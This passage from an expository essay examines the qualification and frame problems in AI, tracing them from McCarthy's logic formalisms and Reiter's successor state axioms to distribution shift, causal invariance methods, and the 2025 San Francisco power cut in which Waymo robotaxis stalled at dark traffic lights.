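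Lehman and colleagues quote the economist Milton Friedman as an opponent of Knight's distinction. He wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. On this view, people need not have thought of the monster, as long as they act as if they had. That might be enough for an economist describing behaviour from outside, but a programmer has to supply the probabilities or a way to compute them. Lehman and colleagues also quote John Kay and Mervyn King, who point out that nobody could discuss the probability of inventing the wheel before someone had the idea of a wheel.

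A trained network may not avoid this difficulty, even though it returns a probability for any input. Lehman and colleagues see no theoretical reason to expect a sensible probability when the input is far from the training data. Their example is an unfamiliar species of mushroom that shares features with species known to be edible. A network may classify it as safe because of the resemblance, even though a sensible forager would leave an unfamiliar mushroom alone.

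A better reply to McCarthy is to use a coarser sample space with only two outcomes, "the boat arrives" and "the boat does not arrive". The second includes sea monsters and anything else the dunce may suggest. Like the abnormality predicate Ab, it covers unspecified trouble, but the 1,000 crossings also gave us a bound on its probability. We can form this sample space without thinking of a monster, so McCarthy's objection doesn't rule it out.

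The coarse version is much less useful once we learn something new. Suppose we see a large fin next to the boat. We now want the probability of failure given a fin, but our two outcomes don't include fins. We can add them, but none of the 1,000 crossings involved a fin, so we can't estimate that probability from the records. McCarthy's objection still holds here, because something other than the probabilities has to determine which facts a program takes into account.

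We can also let the sample space grow. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) adds "growing awareness" to the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, so the model can expand to include situations it previously lacked. The paper bounds the learner's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best strategy, and the bound is competitive with those for methods that never face unknown unknowns. The analysis doesn't yet extend to continuous states and actions. Expanding the model this way is like adding a sentence about leaks to McCarthy's program, and it has the same drawback, because an exception has to be encountered before it can be added.

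People can sometimes prepare for trouble without listing what might go wrong or estimating how likely it is. Lehman and colleagues mention an aircraft that carries more fuel than the trip requires. The extra fuel adds weight, which is a slight disadvantage on a normal flight, but it helps in many emergencies that nobody has predicted.

### When nothing is missing from the list

A distribution can change even when everyone knew about every condition involved. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that answer only when they are confident enough. One of its tests used CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Some of these requests are out of scope, meaning the assistant doesn't handle them. They made up 6.25% of the data used to evaluate the system. When their share rose to 30%, the precision of the old policy fell to 0.753.

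Reweighting the data to match the new frequencies restored precision to 0.935, but coverage, the share of requests that the system answers, fell to 0.455. This case does not resemble a missing premise, because the rule "decline any request that is out of scope" is equally correct whether such requests make up 6% or 30% of the total.

Reweighting multiplies the importance of each kind of input by P_test(x)/P_train(x), its new frequency divided by its old one. If the training data contained no leaking boats, the denominator is zero and the method can't correct for them. A National Academies report proposes dividing a task into scenarios and training a component to keep risk low under a range of probabilities for those scenarios. That should help when a familiar scenario becomes more common, but it has a related limit because someone has to list the scenarios first. According to the same report,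 designers find it hard to anticipate how novelty will arise.

An unlisted exception can also exist without any shift. If one boat in a hundred leaks and sinks, both in training and in use, the distribution hasn't changed, and a model that always predicts safe arrival will still be right about 99% of the time. But the rule "boats can cross" is still false, and its list of exceptions is still incomplete. The two problems coincide only when an unlisted condition was absent or very rare in the training data and then turns up in use.

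The two problems also need different repairs. McCarthy's programmer can handle a leak by adding two sentences. When a trained system meets a new category of object, Dietterich recommended in a 2024 talk collecting examples and retraining. For a new hazard, engineers have to find out when it occurs, define the region to avoid and retrain the controller, perhaps after adding sensors and variables.

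*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that what earlier programmers wrote as rules is now in the training distribution, the loss function, the architecture, the selection of data and how engineers deploy the system. If a network depends on boats being sound, that dependence may be spread over many weights. Nobody can find the relevant line and add "unless it leaks". Retraining on leaking boats may also change the network's answers about sound ones.

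This contrast is only partial. Dietterich warns that anything we add to a model may contain an error that inference can then spread, and this applies to logical sentences too. A user can also tell a language model in plain words that the boat leaks, which is close to adding a premise, but nothing guarantees that its answer will depend on that statement the way a proof depends on its premises.

Large general-purpose models do help with a different part of the qualification problem. Dietterich distinguishes between what a system can represent (the "modeled universe"), what its designer knows about (the "known universe"), and everything that is possible. MYCIN's designers knew about death, but its modeled universe didn't include it. In Dietterich's view, large models bring the modeled universe close to the known one, although what they have learned may be unreliable. Designers would then meet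 fewer exceptions that their system can't represent, but some possibilities would still be unknown to everyone.

### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped mid-ride and disrupted traffic. According to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025), Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening.

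Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says the cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. It attributes the cars' delays to confirmation checks, which a car sometimes requests before it proceeds. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

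Some made-up figures show how this can happen. Suppose cars ask for confirmation at one dark light in ten, and Waymo can answer one request a minute. In a small power cut, cars reach five dark lights a minute and send one request every two minutes, so there is little delay. In a large one, they reach twenty dark lights a minute and send two requests a minute. The backlog then grows by one car a minute, so sixty cars are waiting after an hour, even though no single junction is harder than in the small power cut.

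Whether we call the incident a shift or a missing qualification depends partly on whether we describe one car or the whole fleet. For one car at one junction, it is a change in frequency, because dark traffic lights were already on the list and became much more common. For the fleet, it looks more like McCarthy's problem, because the procedure "if unsure, ask for confirmation" works unless too many other cars ask at once. Someone at Waymo may have thought of this exception, but the procedure didn't allow for it on that scale.

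The 7,000 dark lights don't give us a failure rate either, because 7,000 is a count of successes and Waymo's account doesn't include the number of cars that got stuck. The earlier calculation would bound the failure rate at about 0.04% only if these were 7,000 independent attempts that had all succeeded. The attempts weren't independent, because each waiting car could lengthen the delay for others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

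A common suggestion is that a machine should stop when it is unsure. Dietterich said in an interview (*AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, Kumar, 2016) that taking energy out of a system is generally a good idea, but that stopping isn't always the best course, for example on an icy road with other cars behind. Another exception arose in San Francisco. One stopped taxi is usually a minor nuisance, but many stopped at once can block the streets that emergency vehicles need.

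Three days after the power cut, Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported Waymo's plan to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo's engineers had identified a relevant condition after it caused trouble and were adding it to what the cars take into account, much as McCarthy's programmer adds a sentence after finding water in the boat. Waymo's statement does not specify whether they did this with a written rule, by retraining a network, or both.

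## How can a program work out what an action leaves unchanged?

Suppose nothing is wrong with the boat and the first two people cross the river. To plan the next crossing, a program also has to establish that the other four are still on the first bank and that the boat still has its oars. Nobody would think to mention these facts, but a program that works by deduction can use them only if they follow from its sentences.

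John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, retells their example, a plan to telephone somebody by looking up the number and dialling it. McCarthy and Hayes wrote down the conditions and effects of both actions, and assumed that the caller had a telephone and a directory and that the other person was at home. They still couldn't prove that the plan would work, because what they had written allowed the caller's telephone to disappear when the number was looked up. So they added that looking up a number doesn't make the telephone disappear or move the other person, though they disliked patching the plan this way.

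### Counting what stays the same

McCarthy and Hayes used the situation calculus, a way to describe change in ordinary logic. They defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at one instant. A program can know only a few facts about a situation. A fluent is a fact that can change over time, such as whether a cup is broken. Soutchanski (2025) notes in *Introduction to Situation Calculus* that McCarthy borrowed the word from Isaac Newton. In later notation, S0 is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s.

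The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, which Murray Shanahan wrote in 2004 and revised in 2016, has an example with just two rules. After someone paints an object, it has the new colour, and after someone moves an object, it has the new position. Object A starts out red and in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden, which produces this situation:

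do(move(A, garden), do(paint(A, blue), S0)).

The program can prove that A is now in the garden but not that A is blue, because both rules would still be true in a world where moving an object changed its colour. To exclude such worlds we need frame axioms, which are sentences about what an action does not change. There are two here: moving an object doesn't affect its colour, and painting it doesn't affect its position.

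Suppose we have 100 actions and 200 fluents, and each action changes three fluents. Of the 100 × 200 = 20,000 action-fluent pairs, only 100 × 3 = 300 are effects, which leaves 19,700 non-effects to state. Stating them can take almost twice as many axioms, because a true-or-false fluent may need one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, therefore put the total at about 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents, or 40,000 here. Their examples of actions that don't affect an object's colour include opening a door and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada.

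Even if somebody writes all these axioms, the program still has to reason with them efficiently. Many of them are also false if anyone else is around. As Schubert remarks, the person you want to telephone may go out while you are looking up the number.

### Letting sleeping dogs lie

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described an early way around the problem. The Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, or STRIPS, was a planning program developed in robot research. The programmer lists only what each action changes, and the program assumes that everything else stays the same. An earlier system by Cordell Green had needed a special axiom that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and then had to prove after each move that a given box was still in its place.

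Each action has a precondition, a delete list and an add list. For "go from a to b", the delete list contains "the robot is at a" and the add list contains "the robot is at b". The program takes its current list of facts, removes whatever the delete list covers and inserts what is on the add list. If the current facts include "box B1 is at c", that sentence stays, and the program doesn't have to prove anything about it. In our example, the programmer describes 300 effects and writes no frame axioms. Drew McDermott later named this approach the "sleeping dog" strategy.

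Facts derived from other facts need more care. Suppose the program has worked out from the positions of two boxes that B1 is next to B2, and the robot then pushes B1 away. The delete list for pushing includes B1's position but not what B1 was next to. Nilsson and Fikes stored each derived fact with the basic facts it came from, so that the program can discard "B1 is next to B2" once either box's position has changed.

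The convention works well when the program has all the relevant information about the current state. If a robot drops a cup and the program has no information about whether the cup is fragile, it is unclear whether "the cup is broken" belongs on the add list. The convention also doesn't guarantee sound results. In his informal notes *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy (1985) observed that programs like STRIPS work because someone has debugged the particular collection of facts they use. A program that has drawn only true conclusions may start to draw false ones when somebody adds another true fact, a problem that McCarthy noted the field calls "brittleness".

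### Persistence as a default

Logicians wanted the same economy without leaving logic. The obvious candidate is a general rule that a fluent keeps its value through an action unless there is evidence to the contrary, which researchers call the common sense law of inertia. With the abnormality predicate, we can write it as

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, do(a, s)),

plus a matching sentence for fluents that are false. The program then assumes as few abnormalities as it can. These two sentences replace all 19,700 non-effects, and they allow for exceptions nobody has thought of yet. If we later realise that moving an object into a pot of paint does change its colour, we add that as an effect, and the program stops assuming that the colour persists in that case.

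Getting this to work took much longer than people expected, partly because of the Yale shooting problem of 1986, in which the obvious axioms also allow an absurd course of events. The default can also lead a program to infer too much. In an example from Schubert's 1990 paper, a robot drops an object that was in one piece. The program has an axiom that fragile objects break when dropped, but no information about whether this one is fragile. Breaking would be an abnormality, so a program that minimises abnormality infers that the object didn't break, and therefore that it wasn't fragile. It has no evidence about what the object is made of, so it should leave both questions open.

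### Reiter's successor state axioms

Another approach starts from the change instead of the action. In 1987 Andrew Haas suggested axioms such as "if the robot was holding an object and now isn't, it put the object down or dropped it". If we know that the robot was holding an object and then only walked across the room, we can conclude by ordinary deduction that the robot is still holding it. Schubert developed the idea and named such sentences explanation closure axioms, because they close the list of possible explanations for a change.

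Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, combined them with the usual axioms about effects into a single formula for each fluent. We collect all the conditions under which an action makes the fluent F true and call them γ⁺. We collect all the conditions under which an action makes it false and call them γ⁻. The successor state axiom for F is then

F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ [F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s)].

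In words, F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action didn't make it false.

Brachman and Levesque work this out for the fluent Broken. They begin with three effects: dropping a fragile object breaks it, a bomb that explodes next to an object breaks it, and repairing an object makes it unbroken. So γ⁺ is "a is the dropping of x and x is fragile, or a is the explosion of a bomb next to x", and γ⁻ is "a is the repair of x". Substituting these into the formula, we find that x is broken after action a if and only if one of the following holds:

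- a is the dropping of x, and x is fragile;
- a is the explosion of a bomb, and x is next to it;
- x was broken already, and a is not the repair of x.

A robot drops a fragile cup that starts out whole, repairs it and then paints the wall. After the drop, the first condition holds, so the cup is broken. After the repair, no condition holds, because repairing is neither dropping nor exploding and the third condition excludes it, so the cup is whole. Painting isn't on the list, so the cup stays whole. Nobody had to write an axiom about painting and cups, because the formula applies to every action a. The formula also handles the object of unknown fragility better than the default did. After a drop, the object is broken if and only if it is fragile, so the program doesn't conclude whether it is broken.

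This needs one successor state axiom per fluent and one precondition axiom per action. With 200 fluents and 100 actions, that is 300 axioms instead of 40,000. We also have to state that actions with different names are different, or the program can't prove that painting isn't a kind of dropping. That takes 4,950 more sentences for 100 actions, but a computer can generate them. Each successor state axiom is short if few actions affect its fluent.

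Reiter's subtitle calls the method "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". Soutchanski explains that "Sometimes" is there because the method only covers actions that happen one at a time, have definite outcomes and take no time, so it doesn't cover tossing a coin or pushing a box gradually across a room. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, adds that the axioms solve the problem of representing what doesn't change but not the problem of inferring it efficiently. To find out whether the cup is broken after a ten-step plan, a program may have to apply the axiom for Broken ten times, even if nine of the steps have nothing to do with the cup.

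### A cat, a cup and a closed list of causes

The saving depends on assuming that γ⁺ and γ⁻ contain all the causes, which Reiter's followers call the causal completeness assumption. The three effects we started with don't rule out other ways for a cup to break, so we need this assumption to get from "dropping a fragile object breaks it" to an "if and only if".

Suppose a cat knocks the cup off the table and breaks it while the robot is painting the wall, and the program has no action for cats. The program records only the painting and checks the axiom. The cup was whole before, the robot hasn't dropped it, and no bomb has exploded, so the program proves that the cup is still whole. With only the original effects, it could not have proved whether the cup was whole or broken. The completeness assumption lets it conclude that nothing changed because no listed cause occurred, and the proof looks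 the same as it would if the cat had never touched the cup.

In an online debate that followed Sandewall's *Position Statement for NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change* (1997), Reiter insisted that a situation is a finite sequence of actions and not a snapshot of the world. The program's situation therefore contains only the actions that somebody has named and recorded, and the cat's isn't among them. Reiter pointed out that the sequence can include actions by others, such as a dog eating the sandwich that the robot was supposed to fetch. But somebody first has to give the program an action for the dog and a way to find out when it has happened.

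Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls such assumptions "hugely and implausibly bold" and distinguishes two versions. One is that we know every possible cause of a kind of change, and the other is that we know everything that actually happened. The first is false for the program with no action for cats. A program with a complete description of dropping can still get the second wrong if a guest drops the cup while nobody is watching. The demands grow with several agents, because the standard multi-agent extension of Reiter's approach requires every agent to know whenever an action occurs (Kelly and Pearce, 2015).

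*Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (Schubert, 1994) defends closed lists when we want only practical certainty. Someone who stays in a room for ten minutes usually knows whether anyone painted the walls, and someone who plans to paint a wall can arrange for nobody to interfere. Schubert admits that a prankster might repaint the wall unnoticed, but the painter can then revise the record of what happened. He also points out that people accept equally fallible rules about effects. For example, most versions of the Yale shooting problem contain an axiom that firing the loaded gun kills the victim, with no exception for a misfire.

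Schubert's comparison shows how close this is to the qualification problem. Something unlisted can stop the change that a rule about effects predicts, or cause a change that a closed list of causes rules out. His defence works for a quiet room over ten minutes, but much less well for a busy street.

STRIPS and the inertia default would also wrongly conclude that the cup is whole, since both keep a fact unless something on record has changed it. If a camera then shows the pieces, a program that uses the default withdraws its conclusion, while one that uses Reiter's axioms is left with a contradiction and needs a separate method for revising its beliefs.

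### When one change brings about another

An action can have effects that its description doesn't list. If a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard, the spoon moves too. The ramification problem is how to derive such indirect effects without writing each one into the description of every action.

Adding a constraint that a cup's contents are always where the cup is doesn't fix a successor state axiom that omits indirect effects. Suppose someone takes a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard, and the axiom for position lists only one cause of change, that someone moves the object itself. Nobody moved the spoon itself, so the program proves that it is still in the cupboard, which contradicts the constraint. Dropping the axiom doesn't settle where the spoon is, because the constraint would also be satisfied if the spoon fell out of the cup and stayed behind. Soutchanski says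 that Reiter's method assumes someone has already worked out all the indirect effects and included them among the direct ones, and calls this a strong assumption.

### Dennett's robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the problem was much larger. In *Cognitive Wheels*, he imagines a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out. It knows the bomb is also on the wagon, but it hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon out will also bring the bomb.

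The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. So the designers build R2D1, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It is still outside the room, listing thousands of implications to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

The STRIPS convention makes R1's mistake easy to make, and a better description of wagons would fix it, but the other two robots have a different problem. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon. It would still have to find that fact among all the others before the explosion. Dennett concludes that the frame problem is not just the problem of induction, which is how to justify beliefs about the future from past experience, because a robot could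 have all the right beliefs and fail to use them in time.

### Fodor on relevance

The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how a robot could decide which of its beliefs to reconsider after an action. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". The robot could reconsider only the relevant beliefs, but which ones are relevant depends on its task. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the relevant effect is that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, or that part of the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, because a program that needs rules to recognise its context must first decide which features of the scene are relevant to recognising it.

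Fodor held that anything might turn out to be relevant to anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the reply that search engines can find every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second. That shows how to retrieve facts quickly, but a person still had to choose what to search for. McDermott replied that people overlook consequences too, so a robot needn't be perfect. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how to decide what to consider and what to ignore. McDermott's point is enough for an engineer who can tolerate some mistakes, but those mistakes will occur wherever the robot ignores something that matters.

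Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on, so switching it off changes every particle in the universe. The logic can handle this, because a successor state axiom for fridgeons would be short. But our figure of three changes per action depended on a sensible choice of fluents, and Fodor asked what justifies that choice.

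### Is this still the frame problem?

In his 1985 notes, McCarthy proposed keeping the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he considered essentially solved by nonmonotonic reasoning, and finding another name for Dennett's problem. He liked McDermott's suggestion, "the prediction problem". Dennett had anticipated this objection, arguing that if solutions to the narrow problem merely push a deeper difficulty somewhere else, the name should apply to that difficulty.

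Hayes went further in the 1997 debate that Sandewall edited, dismissing even the narrow problem as an artefact of the situation calculus. He noted that researchers in industrial planning didn't seem troubled by it. Reiter replied that they avoided it by assuming complete information about the world, and challenged anyone to plan with incomplete information without solving the problem. Shanahan added that it arises in any logical formalism that describes the effects of actions.

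McCarthy seems right that there are two problems, because a programmer can write 300 axioms in place of 40,000 without any theory of relevance. But Dennett has a point that this only moves the difficulty, since Reiter's formula requires a list of causes and somebody has to decide what belongs on it.

Shanahan writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the technical problem is "more-or-less solved". He has a stake in this claim because he published a book called *Solving the Frame Problem* in 1997, but he also cites a 2015 history by Vladimir Lifschitz, and the logicians' methods do give the right answers in the cases they were built for. He leaves open how a system could work out what is relevant when anything might be, and how it could do so without examining everything. He thinks these questions still pose a real threat to the philosophical view that the mind works by inference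 over sentence-like beliefs. He reports that researchers who build robots without such sentences don't meet the logical problem in their daily work, though some philosophers argue that a version of it also arises in neural networks.

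## Does coping with new data also need an assumption about what stays the same?

A trained classifier has no frame axioms, but anyone who uses it on data from a new source has to assume that something carries over from the old one. Suppose a car's camera system misjudges the distance to the vehicle ahead in 1% of images from dry roads and 20% of images from wet ones. In the test data, 90% of the images show dry roads, so the overall error rate is

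0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

The manufacturer now wants to sell the system in a rainier country, where half the images will show wet roads. The same sum gives

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%.

We can calculate this without labelled images from the new country, but the answer is right only if the error rates of 1% and 20% also hold there. The calculation changes the two frequencies and keeps the error rates, much as STRIPS changes the facts on an action's lists and keeps all the others.

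These error rates might not stay the same in the new country. Suppose the system errs on 10% of images in drizzle and 60% in heavy rain, and four-fifths of the wet images in the test data show drizzle, which gives the 20% error rate on wet roads (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%). If half the wet images in the new country show heavy rain, the error rate on wet roads is 35% and the overall rate is 18%. The error rates in drizzle and in heavy rain are unchanged, but "wet" is too coarse a category for its error rate to stay the same. Fodor made a similar complaint about fluents, that whether most things stay the same depends on how we describe them.

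### What each method holds fixed

Under covariate shift, what persists is P(y|x), and importance weighting, the reweighting method that failed for leaking boats, relies on this. If x can take a finite number of values, the risk on the new data is

R_test(f) = Σ P_test(x) E[ℓ(f(x), y) | x] = Σ P_train(x) w(x) E[ℓ(f(x), y) | x],

where w(x) = P_test(x)/P_train(x). The expected loss for a given x depends on P(y|x), so we can estimate it from the training data only if P(y|x) is the same in both places.

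In the road example, each dry image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each wet image gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Engineers can use these weights to estimate the new error rate or to refit the model so that errors on wet roads count for more. The weighted estimate is noisier because, out of 1,000 images, the 100 wet ones carry half the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the weighted sample is equivalent to about 360 unweighted images.

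Other methods depend on something else staying the same, because the old data would be irrelevant to the new if nothing carried over. Correcting for label shift requires P(x|y) to stay the same, as it did in the example of the two clinics. Even engineers who collect new labels and retrain have to assume that the source won't change again before they use the model.

In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) build this assumption into their definition of robustness, which requires one thing to stay stable, within some tolerance, when another changes in specified ways. One of their examples is a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during training, but couldn't grade many of the images taken in Thai clinics because the lighting was poor. A claim that such a model is robust is incomplete unless it names the changes the model can withstand.

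### Two sides of a street

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that we can't, in general, check the persistence assumption by looking at the new inputs.

Imagine a long street with odd-numbered houses on one side and even-numbered houses on the other. We have records only for the odd side, where no house has ever flooded, and must predict which even-numbered houses will flood. Either a river runs behind the even side and every house there floods, or there is no river and none of them does. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no house is in both sets and so no house's chance of flooding can differ between the sets. The odd and even numbers are also spread along the street in almost the same way.

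Our data are identical in the two worlds, so we make the same predictions in both. If a fraction e of the predictions is wrong in the first world, then 1 − e is wrong in the second. So in at least one of the worlds, we get half or more of the houses wrong.

The proof by Ben-David and colleagues uses points on a line in the same way. For any learning algorithm, and any number of labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones, some labelling satisfies covariate shift and still gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more. This is true even when the old and new inputs have almost the same distribution. The house example also works if the even-numbered houses are within the support of the training data, because we can give each of them a tiny probability of appearing there and a sample of realistic size will still contain hardly any.

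In another of their examples, reweighting can either succeed or fail. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the model can only choose a threshold, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. In the training data, the label is 0 for inputs between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the inputs. Suppose the new inputs all fall in that top tenth. Reweighting then gives no weight to training data below 0.9 and moves the threshold up to 1. If inputs in the top tenth are still labelled 1, reweighting gets every new case right and ordinary training gets every one wrong. If they are now all labelled 0, the results are reversed. The unlabelled inputs are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to decide which method to use.

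Unlabelled data can still help if we add assumptions. Earlier work had shown that learning succeeds if the old and new inputs are similarly distributed and some function in the family has low error on both. We can estimate the similarity from unlabelled inputs, but we have to assume the low error because it depends on the new labels. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner also found some settings with strong assumptions in which unlabelled examples from the new source can replace many of the labels that would otherwise be needed.

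### Jamming the barometer

If we can't tell from the new inputs that P(y|x) stays the same, we need some other reason to believe it does. A common reason is that x causes y.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causation, connected this idea to the frame problem in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013), a paper from 1994. He contrasts observing a barometer reading with setting it by hand. A low reading is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down isn't. We can work out from an ordinary probability distribution how to revise our beliefs after an observation, but not after an action. Pearl described specifying what an action does to the probabilities as a version of the "infamous frame problem".

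His solution divides the distribution into mechanisms, each of which gives the probabilities for one variable given its direct causes. If air pressure p affects both the barometer reading b and storms s, then

P(p, b, s) = P(p) P(b|p) P(s|p).

Jamming the needle replaces P(b|p) and leaves the other two factors unchanged. Each function "is presumed to remain constant unless specifically altered", which is the common sense law of inertia applied to mechanisms instead of facts. We can also work out indirect effects from the unchanged mechanisms.

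Suppose pressure is low on 20% of days, storms occur on 70% of those days and 10% of the others, and at first the barometer is accurate. A model trained on barometer readings learns that a low reading means a 70% chance of a storm. If the needle jams at "low", storms follow only 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22% of low readings. A model trained on the pressure itself is still correct. Freiesleben and Grote mention a similar medical case, in which a model diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using hooks visible at the edges of the images.

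Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reverse the argument and use invariance to find causes. Their starting point is that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same when somebody interferes with other variables, provided nobody interferes with Y itself. In symbols,

Y^e = g(X_S^e, ε^e),

where e is the environment, S is the set of direct causes and ε is random noise independent of them. The function g and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment.

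The method takes data from several environments and tests every subset of the predictors for this kind of invariance. It then reports only the predictors that appear in every subset that passes. With data from days before and after the needle jams, pressure passes, but the barometer alone fails because the chance of a storm after a low reading drops from 70% to 22%. If the assumptions hold, the user can limit the probability of reporting a false cause to, say, 5%. When the environments don't differ, the empty subset can pass, and the method then reports no causes.

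Peters and colleagues tried this on data from experiments that disabled individual genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells. Once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene is a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

The requirement that nobody interferes with Y is much like Reiter's completeness assumption, because both exclude changes from causes outside the model. If a warmer climate makes storms more likely at the same pressure, P(s|p) changes and the guarantee no longer applies. Peters and colleagues trace the invariance of causal relations to work on "autonomy" by the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1944, 25 years before McCarthy and Hayes described the frame problem, so the resemblance doesn't seem to come from borrowing.

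### Few changes, in the right description

A causal model is much less useful if every mechanism changes at once. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) proposes the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is that small changes in a distribution tend to affect only a few of its causal mechanisms. The logicians made a similar assumption, that each action changes only a few fluents.

This depends on how we divide up the distribution. We could also write the barometer example as

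P(p, b, s) = P(b) P(s|b) P(p|b, s),

which is just as correct mathematically. But when the needle jams, the probability of a low reading rises from 20% to 100%, and the probability of a storm given a low reading falls from 70% to 22%. The probability that pressure is low, given a low reading and no storm, falls from 100% to about 8%. All three factors change, compared with one in the causal version. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) explains why this matters in practice: engineers can adapt only the changed part of a causal model, but would have to refit the whole of a non-causal one.

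*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) uses the same fact to choose between causal diagrams. For each diagram, its method counts how many conditional distributions change between pairs of environments and favours diagrams with few changes. This is a little like minimising abnormality in circumscription and has a similar risk, because the true explanation may involve more changes than the simplest one.

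Recent work still tends to assume that changes are sparse. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which analyses social surveys, uses a prior that favours low probabilities of change. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that mechanisms change independently and that each differs between two contexts less than half the time. If the mechanisms of two observed variables nevertheless keep changing together, it treats this as a sign that something hidden affects both variables.

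### When to give up a useful clue

A model that uses only stable relationships gives up accuracy when conditions stay the same. Suppose such a model is right 75% of the time in all conditions. An ordinary model also uses an unstable clue, and is right 90% of the time while the clue works and 40% once it fails. If the clue fails in a fraction q of cases, the ordinary model's accuracy is 90% − 50% × q, which is higher than 75% when q is below 0.3. An engineer may still prefer the stable model if the failures would come all at once or do serious harm.

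Some methods also look for the wrong kind of invariance. They search for features that have the same distribution in the old and new data, then train a classifier on them. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which this fails even though the classifier does well on the old data. The same failure can occur when predicting from temperature whether a city's electricity demand will be high. Demand is high on colder-than-average days in a cold city, where people heat their homes, and on hotter-than-average days in a hot city, where they cool them. If we subtract each city's average temperature, the inputs can have the same distribution in both cities, but the rule learned in the cold city is wrong every day in the hot one.

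Matching the features can also be stricter than necessary. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that how far the support of the old data covers the new data often matters more than whether the features match. In the camera example, features that had the same distribution in a country with 10% wet roads and one with 50% would have to leave out whether the road was wet. The training data already include wet roads, so it would be better to keep that information and reweight the data.

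The 2025 National Academies report said that the theory of causation had matured, but that causal methods often need data from controlled interventions, which may be hard to obtain in safety-critical work. It also warned that a single model built to withstand many distributions may be too conservative to perform well. It recommended research on combining robustness with real-time adaptation, for example by switching between models.

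### One car and many cars

The match with the frame problem is weaker than it appears, because different things persist. A frame axiom concerns what an action does to a particular thing, such as whether a cup is still whole after a robot paints the wall, while P(y|x) describes a population.

*Action Networks* (Darwiche and Goldszmidt, 2013), another paper from 1994, discusses a car whose engine starts 90% of the time when the driver turns the key. The driver tries several times and it never starts. A model that carries forward only whether the engine is running still predicts a 90% chance of success on the next attempt. Most of us would expect another failure, because whatever is wrong with the car is probably still wrong. Darwiche and Goldszmidt therefore added a variable for unlisted exceptions, such as a banana in the tailpipe, and assumed that these tend to persist too.

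Suppose 90% of a large group of cars start on the first attempt. This could be because every car fails at random one time in ten, or because nine cars in ten always start and the tenth never does. After one failure, the chance that the same car starts next time is 90% in the first case and zero in the second. We can't tell which case we are in from the overall rate, even if it is 90% again next year. A garage's overall rate may also fall to 70% because it begins to accept older cars, even though no individual car has changed.

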